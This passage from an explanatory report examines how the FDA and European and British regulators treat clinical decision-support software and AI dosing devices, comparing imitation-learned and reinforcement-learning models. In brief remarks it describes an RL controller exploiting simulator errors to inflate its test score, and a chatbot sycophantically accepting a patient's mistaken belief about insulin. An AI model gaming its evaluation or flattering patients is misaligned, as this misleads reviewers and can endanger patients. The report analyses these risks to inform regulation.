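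Two of the agency's examples differ mainly in what they disclose. Both tools rank drugs, one for cancer and the other for depression, by analysing results from a database of clinical studies. The cancer tool provides the full study reports and identifies the studies that best match the patient, so it can be exempt. The depression tool does neither, so it is a device.

In another example, developers trained an algorithm on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites to suggest what to do after a mammogram. Although the decision isn't urgent and the software offers a list of options, the FDA classes the software as a device because clinicians cannot tell exactly which inputs it uses, whether the validation data were independent of the training data, or which variables most influenced the advice.

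A large training set doesn't make up for those gaps. The FDA doesn't require a simple algorithm, and its recommendations apply regardless of the software's complexity. A developer could try to satisfy them with a post-hoc explanation such as a SHAP list, but it is unclear from the guidance whether that would be enough. A short decision tree avoids much of the problem because the developer can show the clinician every step that led to the software's recommendation.

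Meeting the criterion doesn't prove that the recommendations are good. The FDA asks developers to describe their validation results but sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software. A clearly explained model could qualify even if it copied doctors' mistakes.

### Urgent decisions and automation bias

The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the independent-review criterion no matter how much its developer discloses, because the clinician has no time to read the explanation.

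The FDA bases this partly on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency argues that urgency makes the bias worse by leaving less time to consider other information. It also considers how much of the decision the software automates.

Covington notes that the FDA does not define "time-critical", but the agency's examples give some idea of the boundary. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain can avoid oversight, but similar software for acute back pain after an injury cannot. A tool that predicts heart attacks and similar events from a few routine measurements can also avoid oversight, unless it predicts events in the next 24 hours. The lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that developers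 still don't know how far ahead a tool must predict to avoid oversight.

### What changed from 2022

The previous version, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* of September 2022, was stricter about software that gives a single answer. The agency held that such software, including software that produces risk scores, failed the criterion on recommendations. In a 2022 webinar with the same title, FDA officials explained that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information.

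According to Covington, this seemed to require developers to offer a list even when only one option made clinical sense. The FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. Such software is still legally a device, but the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices. Its examples include several risk scores and software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

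Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes software with a single recommendation as potentially non-device, but the FDA has not taken that position. Gonzalez and Newberger observe that the outcome for developers is the same as if it had, except that the agency can later withdraw its enforcement discretion. The FDA also has not defined "clinically appropriate". More than one antibiotic will often be reasonable, so the agency may intend to apply the phrase generously, but a developer would take a risk by assuming so.

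The FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias, and most of its discussion of urgency, from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review. This makes little practical difference because software has to meet both criteria.

The change in what developers should disclose may matter more. In 2022 the FDA asked for a summary of the software's logic or methods. It now asks for a summary of the "general approach", which could include the logic or methods, and advises developers not to overload clinicians with information. Gonzalez and Newberger expect companies with complex or proprietary algorithms to welcome the change. If they are right that less detail is enough, readable models have lost some of their regulatory advantage.

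### Three systems under the criteria

The table applies the criteria to three kinds of system. The classifications are inferences from the statute and the FDA's examples, since the agency has not ruled on these systems.

| Criterion | Arthritis tree that lists common treatments | RL system that advises on vasopressors in sepsis | Controller that reads a continuous glucose monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
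| No images, signals or patterns | Met | Probably not met if it uses frequent monitor readings | Not met |
| Medical information | Met | Depends on the inputs | Not met |
| Recommendations to a professional | Met | Not met if it gives one specific dose | Not met |
| Independent review | Met with enough disclosure | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Not met |
| Likely status | Not a device | Device | Device |

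The arthritis tree closely resembles one of the FDA's examples, software that reads the type of arthritis from a patient's record and ranks the available treatments. Visits in Matsson and colleagues' registry were usually about six months apart, so doctors would have time to consider the advice. The tree would have to use recorded findings rather than analyse X-rays or other images itself.

The number of treatments the software shows also matters. A version that lists the three most common choices gives doctors options, while one that shows only the most common choice gives a single specific output. Doctors in the registry chose among eight options, so the developer could seldom claim that only one was appropriate. The three-choice version is therefore easier to exempt, and Matsson and colleagues also found it easier to evaluate from past records.

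Suppose a developer replaced the tree with an RL model that used the same information and listed the three drugs with the highest expected long-run reward. The inputs, user and urgency would be the same, so the legal result would depend on whether doctors could review the basis for the ranking. The tree's developer could say that 50% of similar patients received drug A, 30% drug B and 15% drug C. The RL developer would have to explain what the reward measures, how the model estimates results over several visits, and how many patients support the estimate. If the reward was itself learned, doctors would also need to know what data it was learned from and how it was checked.

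A reinforcement learning model's recommendation is harder to explain than a simple imitation model's, though not impossible, and an imitation model too complex to read would be no easier to explain. Even with a simple imitation model, an explanation such as "most doctors chose this drug" shows a clinician what was common but not why the drug should help the patient.

The AI Clinician, the sepsis system, would have much more trouble qualifying because it recommends doses for four-hour periods in patients whose condition can change quickly. If it gives one specific dose, it also fails the criterion on recommendations, and doctors disagree too much about sepsis treatment for its developer to argue that only one dose is appropriate. Showing several doses would solve that problem but not the urgency. Urgency is part of the reason the FDA classes software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm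 as a device.

Retraining the sepsis system to copy doctors would not change any of this. A vasopressor adviser built as a short, readable tree would still support an urgent decision, probably with the same frequent measurements. The exempt software that suggests fluids based on daily blood tests could in principle use a model trained by either method, as long as it offered several options and explained them adequately.

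The glucose controller fails every criterion. Its input is a pattern, and it adjusts insulin without waiting for a health professional to review each dose. The FDA classes software as a device even if it only checks a glucose monitor every 30 minutes and warns the patient's clinician of possible hypoglycaemia. The University of Virginia's neural network is therefore a device, like the algorithm it copies, and a controller trained by RL would be one too.

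An insulin adviser for hospital doctors, such as the imitation-learned iNCDSS, is a closer case. It can work from separate finger-prick readings, and a physician approves each dose. The FDA's examples don't make clear whether several readings a day form a pattern. However, a recommended number of units looks like a specific treatment output, and a slightly different dose would usually also be reasonable. The system would therefore probably be a device, even though it learned from doctors.

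### Whether the exemption is too wide or too narrow

Some critics think the exemption leaves important software unchecked. Gonzalez and Newberger believe the FDA has at times been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and suggested diagnoses could endanger patients if developers have not validated them properly. They note that the agency issued the new guidance without first asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size.

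This concern also applies to the arthritis tree. The exemption depends on a doctor noticing bad advice, but reading the tree would not reveal an allergy that other doctors knew about and never recorded. Doctors may also accept bad advice they could have checked, as most optometrists did in the glaucoma experiment when a fully readable scorecard was wrong. An unsuitable arthritis drug could also harm a patient over months, even if no decision was urgent.

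The FDA's 2019 draft drew on an international system for classifying software by risk, but the agency dropped this from the 2022 version. Under the current criteria, a tool for a slow but serious disease can avoid review more easily than one for a minor problem that needs an immediate decision.

Under the U.S. Code, the FDA can bring an exempt software function back under its authority if it finds that using the software would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comments. This is a useful safeguard, but the agency needs evidence that software it has not reviewed is dangerous.

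Software that hospitals build for themselves poses a related problem. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use, instead of regulating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

Other critics say the FDA regulates too much. The CDS Coalition includes software developers, patient organisations, clinical societies, healthcare providers and insurers (Healthcare IT News, *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance*). In February 2023 it petitioned the FDA to withdraw the 2022 guidance, arguing that the agency was trying to regulate clinical practice and was violating the 2016 law (RAPS, *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*). Barbara Evans, a law professor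 at the University of Florida, filed a second petition that July (McCarty, 2023, *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*).

MedTech Dive reported that the coalition wanted software to be able to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and didn't want urgency to automatically make software a device. Some organisations, including Bayesian Health, which makes software for detecting sepsis, welcomed the clarity of the 2022 guidance. The 2026 version partly meets the request about single recommendations, but through enforcement discretion rather than a new reading of the law. It leaves the position on urgency largely unchanged.

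Both sides can cite the wording of the statute. The exemption does not mention urgency or automation bias, but the FDA can reply that nobody can review the basis for a recommendation without time to do so. The U.S. Code requires the agency to consider whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity for review only when deciding whether to bring dangerous software back under its authority. Critics could argue that Congress meant the FDA to deal with urgent software through that procedure, with published evidence and public comment, instead of excluding it from the exemption at the start.

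The evidence for automation bias is also disputed. Cooley complains that the FDA supports its concern with only one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference. More recent experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, so the general concern is well founded. But the experiments described earlier did not compare urgent decisions with unhurried ones, so they don't test the agency's claim that time pressure makes the bias worse.

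If the coalition's view of urgency prevailed, a vasopressor adviser could qualify for the exemption by using only separate test results, offering several doses and explaining them well enough. It could qualify whether it had learned from rewards or from doctors' decisions. A controller that reads a continuous glucose monitor would remain a device, because the statute itself denies the exemption to software that analyses patterns and signals.

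## What evidence regulators ask of a reviewed device

The FDA sorts devices, including software that counts as a medical device, by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). Most Class I devices can go on sale without review. For the others, the evidence the FDA requires depends on the class and on whether a comparable product is already on the market.

### Three routes to the American market

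| Route | Devices | What the developer must show | FDA's target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) notification | Mostly Class II devices with a comparable product on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to that product | 90 days |
| De Novo request | New kinds of device with low or moderate risk | General rules, plus any special ones for this kind of device, are enough to keep it safe and effective | 150 days |
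| Premarket approval | Class III devices | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials | 180 days, or 320 with an advisory panel |

The targets leave out any time the FDA spends waiting for the developer.

In a 510(k), the comparable product is called the predicate. The FDA first checks that the new device has the same intended use. If the two work differently, it then considers whether the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they do, the developer can't use this route. Otherwise, the developer only has to show with data that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. This route is often quicker because the agency already knows what tends to go wrong with such devices and which tests reveal it.

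A successful De Novo request shortens the path for later developers, who can use the new device as a predicate. In 2019 the FDA used this route to create a category for controllers that calculate insulin doses from glucose readings and send them to a pump. Even with a predicate, developers in that category must still provide clinical data and a study of whether people can use the device safely.

The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in 2011 that the 510(k) route's comparison with an older device is not a real test of safety and effectiveness. A mediocre device can be cleared if its predicate is mediocre too.

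The training method doesn't affect which regulatory route a device takes. A developer of an RL system that advises on vasopressors in sepsis would need a predicate with that intended use. Without one, the developer would need a De Novo request or premarket approval, even if the system were retrained to copy doctors.

### Copying an authorised algorithm

The FDA accepts in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that an AI device can be substantially equivalent to one without AI if it has the same intended use and the AI doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A neural network that copies a conventional insulin controller could therefore, in principle, qualify for 510(k) clearance. The University of Virginia's network could not have used the original controller as its predicate, because that controller was experimental and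 a predicate must be legally on the market.

Even if the original had been an authorised product and the network copy's doses hardly differed from its own, a reviewer might worry about inputs unlike the network's training data, such as readings from a failing sensor. The original calculates each dose from a forecast that an engineer can inspect, but the network doesn't use such a forecast. If the FDA treated this as a different question of safety, the copy would lose the short route. If the FDA treated it as a familiar question that extra tests could answer, the developer could run both versions on millions of simulated readings, including faulty ones, and report the largest and average differences in dose.

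The developer of an RL controller with the same intended use could cite the same predicate. But the developer would presumably want the controller to give different doses, so agreement with the predicate would be weak evidence that it is safe. Showing its safety would probably require a larger clinical study.

Under this route, the predicate has to be a product, so even perfect agreement with specialists does not make a model equivalent to anything on the market. The case for easier approval of imitation is therefore strongest when the model imitates an authorised device rather than doctors.

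### Testing the finished model

The FDA published its draft guidance in January 2025. The guidance was still not final in October 2026, when the agency made finishing it a priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Developers don't have to follow the guidance even once it is final, but it is a good indication of what reviewers look for because the FDA based it on experience of reviewing AI devices.

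AI developers often use "validation" to mean tuning a model or choosing between versions. The FDA uses it only for evidence that a device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. If a developer trains seven policies and reports the best one's score on the data used to choose it, they haven't validated that policy in the FDA's sense and would need fresh data to do so.

The agency says that test data should generally come from different clinical sites than the training data, and that developers should keep the test data from the people building the model. It also warns that data from other countries can bias a model if patients or medical practice differ. Both Shanghai insulin systems would face this problem in the United States. The problem may be worse for imitation models because they learn local practice directly, while RL models learn it through patients' responses to the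 doses that local doctors chose.

Developers also need a reference standard, which the FDA describes as the best available truth about a patient's condition. If clinicians supply it, the agency asks how many there were, what their qualifications were, what information they saw, and how much they disagreed. RL-DITR's comparison with three specialists could be reported this way. But the FDA's examples of clinical tasks are classifying a disease, outlining a structure on a scan, and detecting or locating something. None involves choosing a treatment, for which the reference standard would be the patient's outcome under every option.

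The FDA encourages developers to consult it early if they plan to use new validation methods. Developers who hope to rely on off-policy evaluation would be wise to do so.

The agency also recommends reporting results for important subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes, races and levels of disease severity, with a confidence interval for every estimate. If a model detects 90% of cases in a test of 500 patients who have the disease, the 95% confidence interval is about 2.6 percentage points either way. For a subgroup of 50 with the same detection rate, it is about 8.3 points either way, so a serious weakness in that subgroup could go unnoticed.

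Subgroups are even harder to assess with off-policy evaluation. In Matsson and colleagues' sepsis data, the policy of giving the most common treatment had an effective sample size of 64. If a subgroup contained a fifth of the patients and the weights were spread evenly, its effective sample size would be about 13. For the RL policy that was easiest to evaluate, it would be about 4. A developer could report either result, but neither would reassure a careful reviewer.

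The FDA also wants labelling to describe the model's data, performance and limits, and to outline the methods used to develop it. It does not mention imitation learning or reinforcement learning in its recommendations on data, labelling and risk.

### Testing the people who use it

Even an accurate model can be dangerous if people misread its output. Human factors testing checks for this by having typical users carry out important tasks under realistic conditions. In a test of an insulin adviser, a nurse might have to notice that a kidney result is missing or that the patient is outside the group the model was designed for.

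The FDA sees a particular risk that users will misunderstand AI, because they may be unable to see how well the model works for different kinds of patient or to follow its logic. It recommends that developers consider this risk from installation onwards and explain how they control it. Developers have more ways to control it when the model is readable, but a screen that explains a decision tree badly could still confuse users.

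Developers commonly test at least 15 people from each group of users. If 10% of users would make a particular mistake, a test with 15 people has about a 79% chance of revealing it. If 5% would make it, the chance is about 54%. These tests are good at finding confusing screens, but they can't show how often doctors will accept a plausible wrong dose after months of use. The experiments on clinicians suggest that this is a danger with both simple and complex models.

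### Watching the model after release

One reason to monitor a model after release is that the systems that supply its inputs can change over time, which the FDA calls data drift. For example, if a hospital bought new glucose meters that read slightly higher, a model that recommends insulin doses would start recommending slightly more.

Rare harms are difficult for one hospital to monitor. Suppose severe hypoglycaemia normally affects 1% of patients and a fault doubles that to 2%. By the usual approximation, about 1,000 patients are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. A ward that treats 50 patients a month would need 20 months, while a maker with data from 20 such wards would need one. This is a good reason for makers to collect the data, although they would depend on hospitals to report it.

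Industry and patient groups disagree about how much monitoring the FDA should require. AdvaMed, a trade group for device makers, argued that existing quality rules provide strong tools and that no single approach suits every AI device, MedTech Dive reported. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told the publication that monitoring standards are looser than they should be. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, but says they don't always do so.

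### Locked models and planned changes

A locked model does not change after release unless its maker issues a new version. Most locked models used for dosing give the same dose whenever they receive the same inputs. Locking makes test results easier to interpret, because patients get the model that the developer tested.

Makers often have good reasons to update a model, but a significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new submission to the FDA. A maker can avoid repeated submissions with a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes for the agency to authorise in advance. The FDA announced its final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 (Fox, *FDA finalizes AI-enabled medical device life cycle plan guidance*). The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress gave the agency explicit authority for them, according to Covington's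 *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. For an imitation-learned insulin adviser, it might work like this:

- Once a year, the maker retrains the model on newer records. The inputs, the type of output and the intended patients stay the same.
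- It tests the new version on 300 patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The average gap from specialists' doses may grow by no more than 0.1 units overall or in any major age group, and the model may never recommend extra insulin for a reading below 70 mg/dL.
- If the new version fails any test, the maker keeps the old one.
- The assessment considers what could go wrong, such as a hospital changing to a more potent insulin.

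Extending the adviser from type 2 to type 1 diabetes would fall outside this plan and need a new submission.

Retraining a model that imitates clinicians also risks training it on its own earlier recommendations. Physicians adopted almost 99% of iNCDSS's recommendations in its trial. If its maker retrained it on records from wards that used it, the new version would learn mostly from the old version's doses, not from independent clinical judgement. The test against specialists' doses would catch some of the resulting errors, but only if the specialists hadn't seen the system's advice.

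An RL model trained offline and then frozen can fit the same framework as a model that imitates clinicians. GLUCOSE learned from a fixed set of records, so its maker could test one finished version and retrain it on a schedule. The retraining plan would need different limits, because agreement with clinicians is not the aim. It could cap how far any dose may move from the previous version's and require evidence on outcomes before a larger change. The cap would matter more than it does for an imitation model, because small changes in the data can switch an RL policy from one dose to a very different one if the two have similar estimated values.

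A system that keeps learning from patients is much harder to review. If a pump adjusted its dosing policy every night for each wearer, 1,000 wearers would receive 365,000 versions in a year, and nobody could test each of them on independent patients before use. Automatic checks would help, but if one update in ten were harmful and the checks missed 5% of those, each wearer would still receive about two harmful versions a year. With the same rates, a model updated once a year would have a 0.5% chance of a harmful release each year.

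FDA guidance does not forbid a device from learning during use. A change control plan can cover automatic updates, and updates that differ between sites or patients. The developer has to define the permitted range of changes and show how to keep the device safe within it. A pump that could learn only to raise or lower a tested dose by up to 10% might qualify, because the developer could test both extremes. Most of the safety evidence would then come from the limits on learning. An imitation model that kept copying its user's latest choices would raise the same difficulty, so the obstacle is learning during use rather than RL itself.

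### Automatic dosing and the simulated patient

An advisory device leaves the final decision to a clinician, but a closed-loop device measures the patient's condition and changes the treatment automatically. The lifecycle draft refers developers to the FDA's separate guidance on closed-loop devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023).

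That guidance focuses on what can go wrong when a measurement controls a treatment that then affects the next measurement. Patients respond differently, sensors fail, and the people nearby may lose track of what the device is doing. Developers need to show that the controller handles these problems and has a fallback mode, such as a fixed safe rate or a return to manual control.

Comparing a copied controller's doses with the original's on recorded inputs is not enough, because small differences can build up in the way Ross and Bagnell described. A pump that recalculates its dose every five minutes does so 288 times a day, so the developer has to test the whole control loop.

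Type 1 diabetes has an unusually good simulator for testing insulin algorithms before they are tried on people. Developed by the universities of Virginia and Padova, it models how glucose responds to meals and insulin in 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. In 2008 the FDA accepted tests in this simulator in place of animal tests of closed-loop insulin algorithms. Kovatchev and colleagues described the approach in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). Researchers could now test an algorithm on hundreds of varied virtual patients, including in situations too dangerous to create on purpose, and move on to people much sooner.

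The simulator replaced animal testing. A good result allowed researchers to ask for permission to study patients, but they still had to show that the algorithm worked in those patients.

Developers can use this precedent for both imitation and RL, but a controller trained by RL in the simulator may learn to exploit the simulator's errors, which would inflate its score when tested in the same simulator. The developer could reduce this problem by testing the controller in a second simulator built on different assumptions.

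Other conditions lack a simulator like the one the FDA accepted for diabetes. The diabetes simulator represents physiology that researchers have measured in detail, whereas ICU-Sepsis fills in most of its treatment effects by rule. The FDA's acceptance of the diabetes simulator is therefore little reason to approve a sepsis policy on the basis of simulated survival.

### Software that can say almost anything

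Most of these methods assume that a developer can list a model's inputs and check its outputs, which is not true of a chatbot. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI (models that produce new text, images or other content). The FDA states on its web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and sets no expectations for future submissions. As of September, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, according to MedTech Dive.

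*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk on two scales. The first rates the harm that could follow from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. The second rates how independently the software acts, on four levels. The table gives an invented example of each for diabetes.

| Level of activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Summarises a week of glucose readings for a doctor |
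| Directs action | Tells a patient to take four more units of insulin |
| Acts under a health professional's supervision | Prepares an insulin order that a doctor must approve |
| Acts on its own | Changes the settings of the patient's pump |

The boundaries are blurry. An answer can become more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, even without words like "recommend" or "should", according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). For example, a chatbot might start by explaining what insulin does and, later in the same conversation, tell the patient how much to take.

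The FDA is considering an evaluation modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. Developers would first test the device on standard sets of questions and tasks, then confirm that it works with real clinical material. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several options for the second step, including past patient data, review by clinicians, prospective studies and "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a live clinic without affecting care. The FDA says a prospective study may not always be necessary.

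Shadow deployment would suit an imitation model well, because its developer could compare its answers with what clinicians did that day. Like old records, it can't show how an RL model's treatment choices would affect patients, because they receive the clinicians' treatment instead. It can still show that the software handles real inputs and doesn't produce absurd advice.

The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She also points out that the paper doesn't explain how developers should set the requirements that a constantly changing device must meet, which seems a more basic problem than choosing the tests.

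Many products would use a general model from another company, which might update it without involving the device maker. The FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the general model alone. The FDA suggests that model companies could voluntarily give it confidential information for device makers to cite in their submissions. For a chatbot trained on people's ratings, a reviewer might have no other way to learn how the company built the reward, because the device maker may not know.

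The FDA treats generative AI separately because its inputs and outputs may be too varied to test with a representative sample. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, quotes the agency contrasting generative AI with "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs". This distinction doesn't depend on whether a model was trained by imitation or RL. A small, frozen dosing network trained by RL counts as conventional software, while a language model trained only to imitate doctors' answers counts as generative AI. The risk scales don't include the training method either.

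According to RAPS's *GenAI*, the paper had drawn more than 500 comments by the 19 October deadline, and their advice varied widely. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers wanted developers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their tools. The AMA, which represents American doctors, called for oversight based on risk.

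In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports using the two scales to manage risk and decide how much evidence a device needs. It opposes using them to assign a device's class or review route, which existing law already governs. It also wants worked examples, because two makers could otherwise place similar products at different levels. The Chamber worries that a small difference in placement could bring a large difference in requirements, and that makers might then design around the boundary instead of the risk. Covington similarly notes that the FDA has not explained how the scales relate to the three device classes.

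The Chamber also objects to the idea of general "competency" and prefers tests of the specific tasks a device will perform. This seems right for dosing, because the experiments on sycophancy suggest that a chatbot could pass a broad medical exam and still accept a patient's mistaken belief about insulin. To catch this, an exam-style test would need to include patients who push for the wrong answer.

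### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, a developer must meet the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 and put a CE mark on the product. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent company called a notified body checks the evidence. Software that informs treatment decisions is usually at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and Class III, the highest, if it could cause death or irreversible harm. An insulin adviser could therefore be in a high class however its developer trained it. The regulation lists closed-loop systems as an example of Class III devices, so it treats automatic insulin controllers more strictly than the FDA, which puts them in Class II.

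European law also offers a limited version of the predicate. A maker can rely on clinical data from an equivalent device if the two have similar technical, biological and clinical characteristics. The regulation counts software algorithms among the technical ones, and official guidance from 2020 says makers should compare the algorithms' working principle, clinical performance and purpose rather than their code. Whether a neural network has the same working principle as the controller it copies is debatable. A company that wants to rely on a competitor's Class III device also needs a contract giving it full access to the competitor's technical file, so it cannot use this route for a copy made without the competitor's agreement.

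The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" AI, which includes AI medical devices that a notified body must assess. Developers must make the system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must provide instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, which includes being aware of automation bias and being able to override or stop the system.

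In practice these duties favour interpretable models, but the Act does not require interpretability. It requires information that helps explain an output only where applicable, so a developer could try to meet the duty with a post-hoc explanation. Human oversight must also match the risk and the setting. Nobody can approve 288 pump decisions a day, so oversight of an automatic controller would have to mean alarms, limits and a way to switch it off.

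The Act requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This could happen if a maker retrained iNCDSS on doses that iNCDSS had recommended. Changes to such a system that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification, so they don't need a new assessment. This is similar to the American change control plan.

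The Act's preamble names RL as one of several ways to train general-purpose models but attaches no duty to it. The Medical Device Regulation doesn't discuss training methods.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the EU AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to other high-risk systems. The duties for devices could still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most of these duties would not apply to them directly. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime.

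Great Britain still regulates medical devices under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended, and accepts many devices that carry the EU's CE mark. Some medical software falls into the lowest class, for which makers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the regulator, has said it intends to move much of this software into higher classes. Stricter duties to monitor devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

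Since 2024 the MHRA has also run AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency and developers work through regulatory problems with real products before the agency writes new rules. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. In 2023 the MHRA, the FDA and Canada's regulator jointly published principles for change control plans, so a developer who prepares a good plan for a locked model can probably reuse much of that plan in Britain, whether the model learned from doctors or from rewards.

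## What has been authorised and used in practice

The FDA's public list of authorised AI devices contains very few products that recommend a treatment, whether they were trained by imitation or by RL. If regulators found imitation-learned models easier to approve, one might expect the list to include many of them and few RL systems.

Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the list up to June 2026. The annual number rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025. Makers often get several versions of one product authorised, so the entries correspond to roughly 1,195 different devices. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the entries. About a quarter of the entries are for scanners and other imaging equipment, where AI typically performs tasks such as reducing image noise.

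### What most authorised AI does

Carey reports in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* that Bill Lotter's team at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute grouped 1,016 authorisations up to December 2024 into 736 devices and sorted them by function. The team found that 84.1% help clinicians assess patients, for example by diagnosing or monitoring them. The other 117 or so help with interventions, but these include software for planning surgery or radiotherapy, so probably far fewer recommend a drug or a dose.

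Only three of the 736 devices worked mainly from electronic health records, the source of data for most of the treatment models described so far. Insulin software, which often uses glucose sensors instead, is also rare on the list. The FDA's clinical chemistry panel, which reviewed DreaMed's insulin adviser, accounts for only nine of Alshahrani's 1,614 entries.

The most common function is measuring or outlining something on an image. Developers usually train such software by supervised learning, which *Evaluating AI-Enabled Clinical Decision and Diagnostic Support Tools Using Real-World Data* (Zusterzeel, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) describes as the method developers use for most machine-learning decision support. The list therefore shows that many supervised models can pass review. But it is weak evidence that a model that copies treatment decisions would pass review easily, because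 an expert can check an outline against the scan but has no comparable answer for checking a treatment recommendation.

Most of these products also reached the market without evidence that patients did better. More than 96% of entries came through the 510(k) route, where the maker compares its product with an older one, and the rest came through *De Novo* requests or premarket approvals. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* reports that, of 717 radiology devices with public documents, 33 (5%) had been tested prospectively and 56 (8%) had been tested with a person in the loop. By August 2026, only 3 of 1,059 cleared radiology devices had a registered prospective trial, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The lack of evidence on patient outcomes is easier to defend for software that measures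 a tumour than for software that chooses a treatment, because the maker of measurement software claims only that the measurement is right.

Once the FDA has authorised one product of a kind, similar ones tend to follow. In 2018 it granted a De Novo request for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery on a brain scan. Alshahrani found 85 later clearances in the same product category, from 27 groups of manufacturers. Developers of drug-dosing software have far fewer earlier products to cite, however they train their models.

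### Four authorised products

| Product | What it does | Authorisation | Training method, where documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreaMed Advisor Pro | Recommends insulin settings to health professionals | De Novo, 2018 | Described only as AI |
| UpDoc | Helps adults follow an insulin plan that their clinician specified | 510(k), 2025 | Company reports using language models |
| Sepsis ImmunoScore | Estimates a patient's risk of sepsis | De Novo, 2024 | Supervised learning |
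| AI-Rad Companion Organs RT | Outlines organs on scans | 510(k), most recently 2026 | RL for one step, according to the maker |

DreaMed Advisor Pro is the clearest case of authorised software that recommends treatment. According to Innolitics' *DreaMed Advisor Pro*, a copy of the FDA's record, the software is meant to help professionals manage type 1 diabetes in patients who use an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor. HCPLive's *Advisor Pro T1D Therapy Software Granted FDA Approval* reports that it bases its recommendations on data from the monitor, the pump and finger-prick tests. The article calls the software "AI-based", which could mean that it copies clinicians, learns from rewards or follows rules that experts wrote.

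DreaMed applied for authorisation in August 2017 and received it in June 2018. Revital Nimri and colleagues published their six-month trial of automated pump settings in 2020, so the first doctors to adopt the software did so without those results. DreaMed has since widened the software's use in stages. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for one later version covers a change to allow patients over 65, and the FDA also reviewed a change for patients who inject insulin instead of using a pump.

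The authorisation created the category "insulin therapy adjustment device", and later products of the same type can use DreaMed's product as a predicate (Federal Register, 2018). The rule for this category requires developers to describe how their software generates its recommendations and to provide data showing that they are clinically valid. An RL system with the same intended use could in principle take this route.

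UpDoc's software received FDA clearance in December 2025. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) describes it as a prescription device for insulin management. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company says that patients talk to a language model, but the software carries out a treatment plan that a health professional specified. The software resembles the Alexa assistant that applied clinicians' insulin rules in an earlier trial.

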